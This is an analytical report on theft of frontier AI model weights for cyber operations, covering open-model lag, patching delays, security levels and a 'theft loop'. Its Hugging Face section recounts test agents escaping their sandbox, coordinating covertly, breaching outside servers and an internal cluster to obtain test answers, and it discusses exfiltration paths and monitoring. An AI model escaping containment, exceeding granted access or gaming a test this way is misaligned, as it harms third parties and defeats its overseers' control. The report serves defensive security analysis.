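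The silence is also weaker evidence about demand than about successful theft, since a state might want the weights and be unable to get them. Until the spring of 2026, no model could finish even AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company, so the cyber motive for a theft was weak for most of this period. Spies had economic reasons to steal a model in 2024 or 2025, but AISI first reported a model getting through a well-configured network by itself in December 2026, and that network was simulated and had no security team.

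### Observations that would change the estimate

The evidence supports a modest version of premise 4. With a model's weights, a state could work in secret, avoid filters and, if the model is unreleased, use abilities that no customer can buy. States would value these advantages, but they have carried out most of their known operations without them. Several observations would change this estimate.

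| Observation | Effect on estimated demand | Publicly known so far |
|---|---|---|
| State hackers look for the machines that hold a developer's weights, or for the code needed to run the model | Raises it a lot | No confirmed case |
| State hackers try to reach unreleased models through vendors or testers | Raises it somewhat, since access may be all they want | A criminal has tried |
| Governments or developers make distillation much harder or costlier | Raises it, by removing a substitute | Companies are tightening controls, and the House committee recommends penalties |
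| Known groups leave commercial accounts after stricter identity checks and become less effective | Raises it, because no substitute was good enough | Not measured |
| Servers seized from state hackers run mostly open-weight models | Lowers it | exploit_agent, of unknown ownership, could use both kinds |
| State hackers with access to a stronger model choose a cheaper one | Lowers it | Unclear, because filters may have made the choice for them |
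| Chinese developers supply their government with unrestricted models of similar strength | Lowers it for China, but not for Russia or North Korea | Not established |

The observation in the first row would settle the most, and AI companies would probably be the first to make it, because even a failed attempt to reach the weights leaves traces in the developer's logs. Companies now publish detailed reports on how hackers misuse their services, but a count of attempts on the weights, even without names or methods, would be better evidence of whether states want them.

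## How long a stolen model keeps its advantage

A state that stole a leading model would have abilities that no customer can buy, but other developers would soon publish models that match it, and defenders would be fixing the vulnerabilities that the stolen copy could exploit. Premise 5 claims that both processes are slow enough to leave time for serious harm.

### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability. It gave two leading Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same tests it had given older closed models, then counted the months between their release dates and those of closed models with similar scores. AISI concluded that the two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September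 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 self-contained tasks. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest eight suit people with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, also found the two models comparable in cyber ability.

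The upper end of the 4-to-7-month estimate comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November. DeepSeek fits the estimate less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model.

AISI is less confident in the comparison on cyber ranges, because it has few of them and can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a skill or couldn't sustain a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The main uncertainty is whether the estimate applies to newer models. At best, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February, and AISI says the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

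#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, released in July, did not repeat the jump. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

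The difference was greatest at the final stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. This is plausible because a model trained on another model's answers learns little about subjects the other model refuses to discuss.

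K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, and Mythos Preview had finished it in only three of ten in April. This suggests a smaller gap, but a difference of two runs in ten could easily be luck.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then compared the model with Mythos Preview, which it had announced on April 7. GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). A gap that small could be due to chance. By this measure, anyone could download an equivalent of Mythos Preview less than five months after its announcement.

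Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous, but the American government's estimate is consistent with its result. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in the Straits Times, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

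The research institute Epoch AI found a longer lag on an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview. The two estimates therefore differ on whether open models have repeated the April jump.

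Irregular's tests support the more cautious view. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, GLM-5.3 reconstructed code from memory in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may have remembered some of those flaws instead of discovering them.

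| Source of the estimate | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Several, up to early 2026 | 5.7 |
| American government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

A stolen model's lead over free ones is mostly on the hardest tasks, and on easier work the lag may already be close to zero. The Israeli firm A Security tested models on web applications with planted flaws, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them per run, more than any of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models did not include Mythos or, apparently, Astra. The-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*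 reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks in Vals AI's test of attacks on simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 percent.

### The thief's calendar

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on the day the model is released. The thief needs a month to get the copy running, or longer without the developer's code. If AISI's estimate holds, an open model of similar ability appears four to seven months after the release. That leaves the thief three to six months in which almost nobody else can use such a model without supervision.

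How long a stolen model keeps its advantage depends heavily on when it was stolen. The figures in the table are the lag minus the setup time, adjusted for the date of the theft.

| Date of theft | Setup takes 1 month | Setup takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before release | 5 to 8 months of use | 3 to 6 months |
| Day of release | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 4 months |
| 2 months after release | 1 to 4 months | 0 to 2 months |

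Stealing a model that has been on sale for a while may give the thief almost no advantage. The best time to steal a model is before its release, when the thief also cannot use it through an account. To keep the lead, a thief would have to steal again about two or three times a year.

Even so, three months is long enough for a large criminal campaign. With 40 agents running at once and each attempt taking 15 hours, one rented server can make 5,760 attempts in three months and 11,520 in six. The attackers would run short of suitable victims, or of people to collect the ransoms, before they ran short of time. Three months would be much tighter for an intelligence service targeting a few well-defended ministries, because getting in can take that long when a failed attempt might alert the target.

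A thief with enough chips and AI engineers could also improve the stolen copy. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training done after the expensive first stage. The two models were released about two months apart. A stolen model is a better starting point than GLM-5.2 was, so a state with strong AI companies might stay ahead of open models for longer than the table suggests. A ransomware gang would have to use the stolen model unchanged.

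### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

Open models fall further behind when closed developers make a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Astra may have been another such jump, judging by its results on AISI's Zero Energy range, on which no open model has a published result. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down.

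Peter Haigh of Britain's NCSC nevertheless expects open models to catch up after the usual lag. According to Help Net Security, he put that lag at 4 to 6 months, citing AISI, and said open models comparable to Astra would likely appear during 2027. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put an open equivalent between January and early April 2027.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, an open model 5.7 months behind can complete tasks about 60 percent as long as those the leading models can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the same lag reduces that figure to 43 percent.

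The lag would lengthen if developers blocked distillation more effectively, governments limited Chinese companies' access to chips, or open developers stopped publishing their strongest models. Zhipu's two-week delay is a small precedent for withholding a model, though the company eventually released the weights.

The lag would shrink if open developers trained their models specifically for cyber work, as Zhipu did, if further training kept producing gains as cheaply as it did for GLM-5.3, or if the leading closed developers slowed down. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, so open models are keeping fairly close in other fields too.

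The measured lag between the release dates of closed and comparable open models can understate a thief's lead when companies hold back finished models. If a developer keeps a model in-house for three months before releasing it, the measured lag is three months shorter, but a thief who took the weights on the day the model was finished still has the same lead over open models.

### Google DeepMind's argument from adaptation

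When an equivalent open model is released, the thief loses its lead, but nobody becomes safer. Defenders can reduce the harm itself, and Google DeepMind relies on this in its *Frontier Safety Framework* when it recommends weaker protection for the weights of a model that is dangerous in cyber attacks than for those of one that can automate AI research.

DeepMind thinks strong security has to prevent enough harm to justify the expense and the slower research. The company expects the harm from cyber ability to shrink as defenders automate their own work and society adapts. It doesn't expect the same for automated AI research. A thief could use a research model to build stronger models with other dangerous abilities, and society could lose some of its ability to govern how fast AI develops.

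A software fix protects every customer who installs it, and the model that found the flaw can often help write the fix. The public has no comparable protection from a rival's faster research. DeepMind's argument is convincing over several years, but the thief's advantage lasts only a few months, so the argument applies only if defenders can adapt within that time.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

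AI has already made it much faster to find flaws and write fixes. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. On average, a task cost about $152 and the systems took 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a patch doesn't protect users until the software's maintainers accept it.

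Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The Firefox browser's source code is public, so an attacker can read a security fix before users receive it in an update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Kumari describes another case, in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, to combine them into an attack. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

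So automated repair helps defenders only if users install the patches quickly, and most organizations don't. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers. Mass exploitation typically showed up within five days. About 8 percent of the flaws were still open after a year. If organizations had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, only 1 percent would have been open by then, so some owners hardly patch at all.

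A thief needs about 30 days to set up the stolen model. By then, more than half of the fixes published on the day of the theft are probably still not installed. These figures predate the best AI tools for defenders, and patching may have become faster since. But Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds ordinary flaws faster than organizations can fix them. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, likewise expected more attacks through known flaws that victims had not patched.

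The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours. Haigh also recommends better protection for administrators' accounts, tested backups, and taking systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them. He acknowledged that none of this advice is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Organizations that have ignored it for years probably won't adapt in the four to seven months before an open equivalent appears.

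### Early access for defenders

Developers can give defenders more time by letting them use a model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave trusted defenders access through a program called Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

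That is a lot of work in a few months, and it is the best evidence for DeepMind's position. But a count of flaws found doesn't measure how many users have received and installed the fixes, which is the slowest part, or how many flaws the defenders missed. If a product has 100 flaws that a model could find and defenders repair 80, the attacker still has 20 to look for and may need only one or two.

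Defenders had almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. At Verizon's rate, organizations could install most of the early fixes in that time, but few of the late ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu gave its own vetted security partners only two weeks with the model. That is enough time to test a model and report some flaws, but far too little for most organizations to install any fixes.

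Early access for defenders also depends on the security of the weights. If a state had copied Mythos Preview in April and needed a month to get it running, defenders would have had a one-month head start against that state, and they probably would not have known they had so little time. DeepMind counts adaptation as a reason to spend less on protecting weights, but defenders get their full planned head start only if the developer can keep the model to itself for that long.

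How much a theft shortens defenders' head start does not settle how much protection the weights need. SL3 is meant to keep out the gangs most likely to attack thousands of victims at once. A state that stole the model would have reason to use it sparingly to avoid revealing the theft. If it did, defenders would lose less than the shortened head start suggests.

### Who is still exposed

People who use an up-to-date phone or browser receive fixes automatically, and large cloud companies have staff who can respond within hours. Both would probably be fairly well protected when an open equivalent of the stolen model appeared, but hospitals and utilities would not. The FBI warned in 2022 that 53 percent of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that more than 70 percent of the water systems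 it had recently inspected did not fully comply with federal law, and some still used default passwords.

These organizations often run equipment they bought to last for decades. Some can't update a device without the manufacturer's approval, or can't turn it off without interrupting care or the water supply. Many also have few technical staff. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* says that owners of cameras, door controls and building systems often don't know which devices they have and seldom patch them.

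Such slow victims add little to the case for protecting weights, even though they would be exposed for the whole of the thief's lead. They are the easiest targets, so attackers need a stolen model least against them. Anyone with a suitable server can already try to break into them with Kimi K3, which is free. If that works on a clinic, keeping Astra's weights safe would do little to protect it.

| Potential victim | Can open models already do the job? | How fast does it adapt? | What a stolen lead adds |
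|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly defended hospital or utility | Sometimes | Over years, if at all | A higher success rate for a few months |
| Well-configured company without a security team | No public evidence | Over weeks or months | Probably the most |
| Ministry or bank with an active security team | No public evidence | Over days or weeks | Help for skilled operators; unproven for a model alone |
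| Organization that the thief entered during the lead | Not relevant | Only after it finds the intruder | Access that outlasts the lead |

Premise 5 is strongest for the second row. Companies in this row patch regularly and use security software, which may still stop most open models, but Astra got past similar defenses in Zero Energy. There are many of these companies, including suppliers to governments and larger firms. A state with Astra's weights could have attacked them from autumn 2026, while an open model might not be able to do the same until spring 2027.

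The last row applies mostly to theft by a state that spies. An intelligence service doesn't lose its footholds when an open model catches up with the stolen one, and Volt Typhoon kept some footholds for years. Unknown flaws found with the stolen model also remain useful until somebody else finds them, as EternalBlue did for the NSA. A service could hardly count on such long secrecy today, though, because many defenders use models to search the same software. A three-month lead could still give a patient service several years of access to some of its targets.

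## Using a stolen model to steal the next one

As long as a stolen model is better than anything its holder could download, the holder can use it to attack any network, including that of the company that trained it. Premise 6 is that the stolen copy makes the next theft easier. If so, a developer that loses one model is more likely to lose later ones. Most other dangerous abilities don't have this effect. The ability to help people make biological weapons, for example, doesn't help them steal the model's successor.

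### The steps of the loop

1. A thief takes a model's weights and gets the copy running.
2. The thief uses the copy against the developer, its suppliers or another AI company.
3. The copy gives the thief a better chance of stealing a newer model than open models and paid accounts would.
4. The newer model is a better hacker, so the thief tries again with a stronger tool.

Published arguments mostly cover only part of this. The column in The Cipher Brief predicts that stolen models will find zero-days, which belongs to step 3, but for use against American infrastructure. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, considers whether weak attackers could gain enough from AI to steal weights from the leading developers. He thinks this is very unlikely unless attack becomes far easier than defense, and he worries more about states in any case.

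On RAND's scale, SL3 is meant to stop OC3 attackers, so a company at SL3 would be no match for an autonomous agent working at OC4, the upper end of the range the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy considers. Whoever stole such an agent could use it against every company below SL4. But the agent would supply only the hacking part of an OC4 operation.

In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China steals an American company's model mainly to speed up its own AI research. The Chinese planners hesitate over when to steal it because they expect the company to notice and tighten its security, so they may get only one chance. This is the opposite of premise 6, since one theft makes the next one harder.

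### Which routes a stolen model helps with

A model that is good at hacking would help with some of RAND's 38 routes to the weights much more than others.

| Kind of route | Number of routes | What a hacking model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, stolen credentials, weak access controls and forgotten copies | 15 | The most, since these are close to what cyber tests measure |
| Attacks specific to AI systems | 5 | Unclear; RAND's experts agreed that these routes were very uncertain |
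| Suppliers and their products | 3 | A lot, if the supplier is easier to break into than the developer |
| Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment, and isolated networks | 3 | Little without special equipment or access |
| Physical access, up to seizure by an army | 7 | Almost nothing |
| Bribery, extortion, planted employees and other pressure on people | 5 | Some help with research and messages |

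The number of routes in a row doesn't show how often thieves would use them. RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and a bribed engineer may be more useful to a thief than all 15 routes in the first row.

A stolen model does little to help a thief steal the next one where security is very weak, because a capable thief gets in anyway. If a state has a 90 percent chance of stealing each new model from a careless company, and having a stolen copy raises that to 95 percent, the copy adds only about 0.14 thefts to the 3.6 expected over four generations of models. A stolen model also helps little where the digital defenses are so good that the thief has to recruit an employee or enter the building.

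The loop matters most between these extremes, for an attacker who is just short of success, perhaps for lack of skilled labor. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, Russian spies hid a backdoor in software updates that about 18,000 organizations installed, then broke into more than 200 of them. Sella Nevo noted in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that people controlled every one of those intrusions by hand. With a capable model, the same number of people could have pursued many more of the 18,000. An attacker trying to steal the next model would have good reason to look for similar access through the AI developer's suppliers.

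The attacker may also be short of zero-days. Nevo called the software and hardware behind machine learning "shockingly insecure", partly because companies rush products to market and partly because the software depends on a vast amount of other people's code. That leaves many flaws for a stolen model to find. The strongest states need this help least. According to Nevo, China requires researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers.

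The original thief has already broken in at least once, so a copy of the model may help the thief less than it helps someone the thief gives it to, such as an allied government that could not have stolen the model itself. In that case premise 6 depends on premise 3, because the copy has to spread before it reaches those it would help most to steal the next model.

### An illustrative calculation

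The following numbers are invented to show how the loop works. Suppose a thief has a 20 percent chance of stealing each new generation of a developer's models, or a 50 percent chance if it already holds the previous generation. Its chance of stealing the second generation is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 26 percent. The last column assumes that any earlier stolen model helps as much as the previous generation does.

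| Generation | No loop | Only the previous model helps | Any earlier stolen model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Expected thefts | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

A stolen model more than doubles the thief's chances of stealing the next one, but the loop adds only about 0.2 to 0.3 thefts. The chance of at least one theft is 59 percent in all three columns because the loop can't start until someone has stolen a model.

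The developer's release schedule affects which column is more accurate. A thief who needs a month to get a copy running and three more to break in may miss the next model but be ready for the one after it. But an old copy becomes less useful as open models catch up, so the last column probably overstates the danger.

#### What preventing the first theft is worth

If the thief steals the first generation, it can expect to steal about 1.16 of the next three, compared with 0.74 if it fails. Preventing the first theft therefore prevents about 1.42 thefts on average, including the first.

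Now suppose the developer has better security, so the thief's chance of success is only 5 percent without a stolen model but still 50 percent with one. Over four generations, the expected number of thefts is 0.29, compared with 0.20 without the loop. The first theft is less likely than before, but it does more damage because it removes more of the developer's protection. After it, the thief can expect 0.95 further thefts instead of 0.21, so preventing it avoids an expected 1.74 thefts, counting the first.

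A stolen model probably wouldn't give a thief the same 50 percent chance however good the defenses are. RAND's layers of defense offer a more realistic way to set the numbers. Nevo noted that if each layer has some chance of failing, adding layers reduces an attacker's overall chance of success exponentially. Suppose the layers are independent, and a thief gets through each one 45 percent of the time without a stolen model and 71 percent of the time with one.

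| Independent layers | Chance without a stolen model | Chance with one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 4 (SL4) | 4% | 25% | 6 |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.2% | 6% | 38 |

Adding layers reduces both chances, but it increases the relative advantage of having a stolen model, because the thief gains a little at every layer. With four layers, the expected number of thefts over four generations is 0.19, or 0.16 without the loop. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would prevent about 0.83 expected thefts with the loop and 0.64 without it. On these assumptions, the loop makes SL4 about 30 percent more valuable, which would strengthen an already close case for SL4 but would not be enough if the case were weak.

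In practice, security layers are not fully independent. Nevo said that they work well against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but help much less against one with 50 or 100. A model that can find flaws in many products at once would bring a thief closer to having 50 or 100, so the table may understate how much a stolen copy helps in attacking a company with many layers.

The loop is also weaker because some ways to steal a model don't involve hacking. If the thief has a 15 percent chance of succeeding through an insider and a 6 percent chance through hacking, its total chance is about 20 percent. To bring the total to 50 percent, a stolen model would have to raise the hacking chance from 6 to 41 percent.

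The other is that everyone's models improve. Suppose open models alone raise the thief's chance to 40 percent, and a stolen model raises it to 50. The expected number of thefts over four generations would be 1.73, more than double the original 0.80, but only 0.13 of that would come from using stolen models to steal later ones. A developer in that position would need much better security whether or not anyone had stolen its earlier models.

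### The breach of Hugging Face

Nobody has publicly documented a thief using a stolen model against an AI company. The closest real event was in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. It had turned off some of their safeguards and placed them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to attack a piece of software and recover a hidden string. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and agents that got stuck began to look for the answers elsewhere. They turned an internal service that supplied software packages into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of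 the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that its models had never solved.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide not to stop the test |
| July 4 to 7 | The service fails; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents find another way through the service and reach the internet |
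| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown attacker |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an alert starts an investigation |
| July 20 and 21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, then announces it |

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. They collected login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online and used them, along with previously unknown flaws in its systems, to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. They did all of this without human direction, and went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

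The agents also gained nothing from it. Many had already found the hidden string, but they had read about the test online and concluded that the string alone would not be enough to pass. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the test lacked the extra check they were worried about.

#### What the breach says about weights

The breach is good evidence for part of step 3. Models working without human direction broke into Hugging Face from outside, found previously unknown flaws on the way and moved through its systems faster than its staff could stop them. The company had a strong reason to keep them out, unlike the simulated companies in most tests.

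But Hugging Face mainly hosts models that other people have published, so it is a different kind of target from a company that guards the weights of a closed model. OpenAI writes that the agents attacked "hardened production environments", but it hasn't published a measurement that places Hugging Face on RAND's scale.

The intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster looks more relevant, because OpenAI has weights that a state would want. The agents reached systems that store passwords and keys. But they started on OpenAI's machines and regained administrator rights with keys that earlier agents had left in storage readable by anyone on the network, so their position was closer to an insider's than to an outside thief's. OpenAI's list of what the agents reached does not include model weights. It says the cluster supports virtual machines but does not explain how far it was from the weights.

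The agents were looking for test answers, not the weights a thief would target, so we can't conclude that the protection around the weights worked. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

There is also less independent evidence about OpenAI's own systems than about Hugging Face's. OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior, but only from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents took over the research cluster on July 19, so the public account of that event comes from OpenAI.

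OpenAI's response suggests it was not fully comfortable with how it had stored the weights. By July 23 it had locked down the weights of the research model and related models. It then moved them to restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began to replace their encryption keys. An intruder in the research systems might therefore have found those copies more easily in June than in August.

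### A defender with a newer model

The developer normally has a stronger model than anyone who stole from it earlier. It can also run more copies and give them its source code and network plans, which an outside attacker has to work out. After the breach, OpenAI used its own models to search important systems for flaws, and it is building tools that will regularly attack its research systems to test their defenses. If the newer model finds and helps fix everything the older one could exploit, the stolen copy is useless against that developer.

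This is the best reply to premise 6, and it applies especially well to AI companies, which have the money, staff and models to defend themselves in this way. But many of their suppliers don't, so a thief who can't break into the developer's systems could use the stolen model on a supplier that writes the developer's software or maintains its buildings.

The developer's lead also disappears if the thief steals a model as soon as the developer finishes training it. Both sides then have the same model, and the developer may not have used it for defense yet.

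A better model does not help if people ignore its warnings or never receive them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The staff who saw the alert on June 27 correctly traced it to the test but let the test continue.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the company improved this monitoring with knowledge of what the agents had done. More importantly, the system examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. A developer can read the reasoning of a model that runs on its own servers, but not that of a stolen copy running on the thief's servers. The defender sees only what the copy does on the network, and OpenAI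 took until July 19 to act on that kind of evidence.

A developer that discovers a theft can also tighten its security, as the planners in AI 2027 feared. If the thief's chance fell from 20 to 10 percent after each successful theft, the expected number of thefts over four generations would be 0.74, slightly below the 0.80 expected if one theft had no effect on the next. To help developers detect thefts, Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, so that the developer can recognize a stolen copy. This would work if the thief sold access to the model, but a thief who uses it only for hacking need not let the developer query it.

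### The size of the weights

A thief who breaks into a developer's network still has to get a very large file out, and a better hacking model doesn't make the file smaller. One of the files that OpenAI's agents took was 731 megabytes. The compressed weights of Kimi K3 are 1.56 terabytes, more than 2,000 times larger.

If outgoing data were capped at one megabyte per second, sending out the smaller file would take 12 minutes and sending out K3's weights would take 18 days.

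Those 18 days help only if the company notices the intruder before the copy is complete. OpenAI's agents first reached Hugging Face's material over the internet on July 8, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came 11 days later. In 11 days, a thief copying K3's weights under the one-megabyte cap would have taken about 60 percent of them. If the thief could halve the size of the file, the copy would have been complete after nine days. Thieves can accept more compression than a company that serves customers, since they can spend time and computing power restoring the model afterward.

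The cap also has to cover every way out and resist tampering. A model that gains administrator rights can change a limit set in software, which is why RAND asks for hardware limits at SL4. A physical limit on the channel holds no matter who controls the computers behind it. It remains the most direct defense against using a stolen model to steal the next one, because it works equally well against old and new models. But RAND's experts were split on whether a company can impose such a limit without disrupting legitimate use.

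### Networks with no outside connection

A thief can't reach a fully isolated network over the internet. Someone has to get physically close to it, trick an employee into carrying a device inside, or recruit a person who works there. Such operations are possible. Nevo said that people had plugged in USB sticks of unknown origin at several American nuclear sites. But these operations depend on spies, and a stolen model could help only with preparation or with controlling what happens once a device is inside.

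RAND's SL5 is designed to close this route as well. It disables most of the hardware's communications and sets strict rules on moving data, which are meant to stop even authorized staff from taking out large amounts. Stealing one model would hardly help a thief steal the next if its weights were kept this way, because hacking skill would make little difference.

Many networks that companies describe as isolated still have indirect paths to the internet. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents in it could reach a shared service that had one. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking direct access is not enough when a system can get out through another system. It is now restricting those indirect paths and adding separate controls to detect large transfers. An attacker who had stolen a model would look for such a path, and finding one takes patience and attention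 to detail, which agents showed in July.

Isolation also can't protect the copies that serve customers, because they have to receive requests from outside. A thief shut out of the isolated network can still try to steal one of those copies, but only once the model is on sale. Unreleased models are more useful to a thief, and the developer can keep them on an isolated network until release, if its researchers can work there.

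## The security companies attach to cyber capability, and what they have

When a model reaches a cyber threshold, companies mostly promise to control who can use it and what it will do for users, and add a broader commitment to guard the weights. They rarely promise to isolate a model's weights just because the model is good at hacking.

### What the frameworks promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists security for model weights among their shared elements. The companies differ over which attackers that security has to stop.

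Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels (SL). In the version of its framework that SaferAI graded in December 2025 for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 for a model that reaches its cyber threshold and at least SL3 for one that can automate AI research. It recommended the lower level for cyber because it expects the harm from cyber attacks to shrink as defenders adapt. SL2 is meant to stop at most a lone professional, so a company that did only what DeepMind recommended could lose the weights to a criminal gang. Google may protect its models better than that.

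OpenAI requires a list of security practices during the development of any model that reaches its High level of cyber capability. Staff must log in from company-managed devices with more than a password, several people must approve changes to critical infrastructure, a security team must be on call around the clock, and outside auditors must check the controls. OpenAI refers only to "external and internal adversaries" in the list, without grading them by capability. It applies the same list to models that reach High in biology or AI self-improvement, whereas DeepMind ranks hacking below AI research.

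OpenAI did not list the safeguards and security controls it would require at the Critical level. It promised to halt further development until it had specified ones that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out this gap in 2025, more than a year before a model reached the level.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm may help explain why its framework doesn't mention states. The definition covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, would not meet it, and neither would the theft of millions of American security clearance files. A state that used a stolen model for years of spying might never cause harm that severe, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms.

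OpenAI set a much lower bar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. A single incident counts if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so NotPetya would have qualified. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that several people must approve access. But the framework's table of three cyber tiers, the upper two of which closely follow High and Critical, does not list security levels for them.

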